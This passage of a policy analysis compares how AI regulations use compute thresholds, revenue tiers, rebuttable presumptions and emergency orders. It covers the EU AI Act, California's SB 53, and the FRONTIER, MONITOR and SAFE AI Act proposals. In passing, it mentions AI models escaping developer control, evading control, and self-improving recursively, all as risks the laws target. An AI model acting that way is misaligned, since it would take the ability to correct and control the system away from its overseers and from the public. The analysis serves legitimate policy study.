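Officials can also designate individual models instead of changing a threshold, as the European Commission can. A designation takes only as long as the investigation behind it, but developers can't tell from a number whether a model will be designated. Each company has a reason to lobby about its own models, and a government could use the power against a company it dislikes. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, warn against relying on the current US executive branch for this reason. They say it can act very quickly, as it did against Anthropic earlier in 2026, but call it capricious. Publishing the criteria and the reasons for each decision would reduce this risk but not remove it.

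An expiry date forces officials to justify a rule again if they want to keep it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes how the July FRONTIER Act would set expiry dates for emergency orders. The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. The secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. A company could therefore be fairly sure that an order wouldn't outlast the reasons for it, but officials might have to repeat the process several times for a model that stayed dangerous.

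Expiry works less well for a general safety duty. If the duty ends unless the legislature renews it, companies that oppose it only have to delay the vote. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission's power to change the threshold lasts five years from August 2024 but renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Lawmakers could also make a threshold fall tenfold if nobody reviews it in time, which would give companies a reason to want the review.

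### A cheap filter followed by a closer test

Even with these methods, a compute threshold doesn't measure danger, so lawmakers often use it only to decide which models to test. Suppose developers release 1,000 models a year, ten of which are dangerous, and fully testing each model costs $2 million. Testing them all would cost $2 billion. If the threshold selects 100 models, including nine of the ten dangerous ones, testing would cost $200 million.

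A dangerous model goes undetected if either stage misses it. If the test recognizes 90 percent of the dangerous models it is used on, the two stages together find about eight of the ten. Even a perfect test would find only nine, because the filter excludes the tenth. Suppose lowering the threshold to include the tenth model meant testing another 200 models, at an additional cost of $400 million. This would give a 90 percent chance of catching the tenth model, so it would be worthwhile if catching that model prevented more than about $444 million of expected harm. The threshold should therefore be fairly low when dangerous models could do a lot of damage.

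Bommasani and colleagues gave similar advice in their report for California's governor. Of the thresholds based on the cost of building a model, they considered training compute the most attractive, but they thought lawmakers should combine it with other measures for most purposes. The right combination depends on what the rule is for. A duty to notify the government before training can depend on compute alone, because little else is known at that stage, but a duty to protect the public from a widely used product could also depend on the number of users. They also recommended that lawmakers provide a way to replace the measure itself, since adjusting the compute threshold doesn't help if compute is no longer a useful measure.

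### Basic duties for many, more for a few

Another combination puts light duties on a large group and adds heavier ones above a threshold. The EU, for example, requires documentation from most developers of general-purpose models and adds risk assessments for models that pose systemic risk. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, the regulator can at least ask for its documentation.

The July FRONTIER Act has three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

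| Tier | Who is in it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | A public report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, and reports of critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | A published safety framework, registration, yearly independent audits, and reports of catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
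| Very large frontier developer | Has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent organization with access at any time |

Compute determines only whether a developer enters the bottom tier. The next two tiers depend on money, so a developer doesn't get heavier duties when its model turns out to be more capable than expected. In its safety framework, however, the developer must describe the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities.

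The spending tests also leave a gap, because a company has to meet both the revenue and the spending figure. A start-up that spent $3 billion building an advanced model but earned nothing, because it used the model only for its own AI research, would stay in the bottom tier. It wouldn't have to publish a report, because it hadn't deployed the model, and it wouldn't need a safety framework or an audit. The government could still issue an emergency order, but it might not know it had a reason to. Requiring a company to meet only one of the two figures would close this gap.

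The draft Great American AI Act, unlike the state laws, would count a company as a frontier developer only if it has more than $50 million in revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A start-up with less revenue would be left out altogether. A revenue test is a reasonable way to spare small firms the cost of an audit, but it is harder to justify exempting them from reporting that a dangerous model has escaped their control.

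### A presumption that developers can contest

The EU combines its compute threshold with individual decisions that can include models below it or exempt models above it. For example, a start-up might plan to train a general-purpose model with 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, many of them used to generate synthetic data that it will mostly throw away.

1. **Presumption.** The total is above 10²⁵, so the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. The start-up must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will meet it, which could be before training begins.
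2. **Rebuttal.** With its notification, the start-up can argue that its model, exceptionally, doesn't pose systemic risk. It submits tests in which the model does much worse than the leading models at programming and biology. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model keeps its classification. Here, the Commission accepts them and the additional duties no longer apply.
3. **Designation.** Eight months later, the start-up gives the model better tools and trains it further with 3 × 10²³ operations, only 2 percent of the original total. The model now matches the leaders at finding software flaws. The Commission can designate it as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.
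4. **Reassessment.** The start-up can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, but it has to give new reasons.

When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission can consider its size, training data, compute, test results, autonomy, tools and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users there. A model can therefore be designated partly because of how many users it has, although the compute threshold doesn't depend on that number.

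The burden of proof is on the start-up in the second step and on the Commission in the third. This probably makes it easier to correct the rules when they cover a model unnecessarily than when they miss a dangerous one. A company facing unnecessary duties has a reason to send the Commission evidence, but a company whose dangerous model falls below the threshold has no reason to draw attention to it, so the Commission needs its own testers or the scientific panel to find such models. The Act also sets no deadline for the Commission to answer a rebuttal, so a start-up could wait a long time to learn whether it has to pay for a full risk assessment.

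### Carrying out SB 53

California's law, SB 53, has no process for rebuttal or designation, and much about how it will work is still undecided. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, published in November, ten months after the law took effect, describes choices the state is making at the start of implementation. These include which companies the law should cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. According to the paper, these choices are likely to affect how California manages AI risks for years.

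The Carnegie report sees SB 53 mainly as a way to collect evidence. If lawmakers regulate too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Requiring companies to describe their safety practices and report incidents gives lawmakers something better to base the next law on. The report finds three areas that need more work:

- California needs more and better organizations that can evaluate models.
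- The government has to get enough information about serious incidents.
- The state has to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

More evaluators would also make SB 53's framework duty more useful. A company may publish a detailed account of its tests, but the state can't do much with it if nobody there can tell good tests from bad ones. Qualified people often have ties to the industry. For example, after working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers moved to Anthropic and an adviser moved to OpenAI. Another writer moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53.

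California is already considering stricter rules. On November 18, a report commissioned by Governor Newsom recommended giving the state powers to limit AI's self-improvement and to shut down a model in an emergency. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature on the report's recommendations from January, according to Hashim and colleagues. A bill passed in 2027 by the usual route would take effect at the start of 2028, two years after SB 53 did.

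### Three proposals in Congress

Three proposals for federal regulation of advanced AI were before Congress in early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the original FRONTIER Act to two committees on July 23. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, outlined a revised version in November. Targeted News Service reports that three House members released the draft text of the SAFE AI Act on December 2 and that Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day.

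All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe the main differences:

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
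| What a developer needs before release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Compliance with safety standards set by the government |
| Support | No formal Republican sponsor | Introduced by a Democrat | One Republican and two Democrats |

None of them would override stronger state laws. This is a large change from the July FRONTIER Act, which would have stopped states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic AI risks. Under that version, too high a federal threshold would have left some models with neither federal nor state rules of this kind. If federal law sets only a minimum, California can correct a federal mistake, but companies may have to comply with several thresholds.

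Under the July FRONTIER Act, training compute determines which models are covered. The comparison by Hashim and colleagues focuses on what the government could do under each proposal, not on which models each covers. The definition of a covered model matters most for MONITOR, because a regulator that must approve every release needs enough staff to review every covered model. Covering too many models would delay harmless ones, while covering too few could allow a dangerous model to be released without approval.

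According to CSIS, OpenAI publicly supported licensing for powerful models around the time of the first international AI safety summit in 2023. A license puts the burden of proof on the developer, as does a safety case that an outsider can reject. A regulator willing to ask for more evidence can also make the requirements stricter as models improve, without needing a new law.

SAFE would give officials even more room to change what companies must do. They could revise the safety standards, limit how fast capabilities grow and require specified levels of human oversight. The last two powers would in effect let them ban fully automated AI research. Congress would have less need to predict the right level of capability, but companies would find it harder to plan and would have a strong reason to lobby the officials who set the limits.

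SAFE also includes a rule that doesn't depend on such judgments. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. A victim wouldn't have to show that the model had tested positive for dangerous capabilities, but would be compensated only if the developer had enough money to pay. SAFE therefore combines capability-indexed rules that can apply before an accident with a capability-agnostic rule that applies afterwards.

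The list of dangers in a law can also go out of date. The July version of the FRONTIER Act defined catastrophic risk in terms of weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and other crimes, and models that evade control. The November revision added a category for recursive self-improvement. Trahan could revise the bill in four months because it had not passed. If Congress had already enacted the July version, it would have had to pass an amendment to add the category.

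Anthropic's draft bill, with its apparent threshold of 10²⁵, would cover more models than the July FRONTIER Act. But in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) considers the draft much weaker than the Act and argues that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. Lobbying of this kind is easy to overlook because debate about the threshold can distract from what the threshold triggers.

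The start dates may matter as much as the thresholds. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the regulator would have 180 days to write the main rules, and large developers would not need frameworks and audits until at least a year after enactment. SAFE would give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt models almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay SAFE's biggest problem. If SAFE became law on January 1, 2027, most of it would begin in July 2028, when reaching a given capability could take about 15 times less compute.

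Some delay is hard to avoid, because the government has to hire evaluators and write standards before it can apply them. The emergency powers are meant to cover the gap, but until the evaluators were in place, the secretary using those powers would depend largely on what companies chose to disclose. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring companies to report incidents and share their existing test results from the first day, since neither duty requires a new standard.
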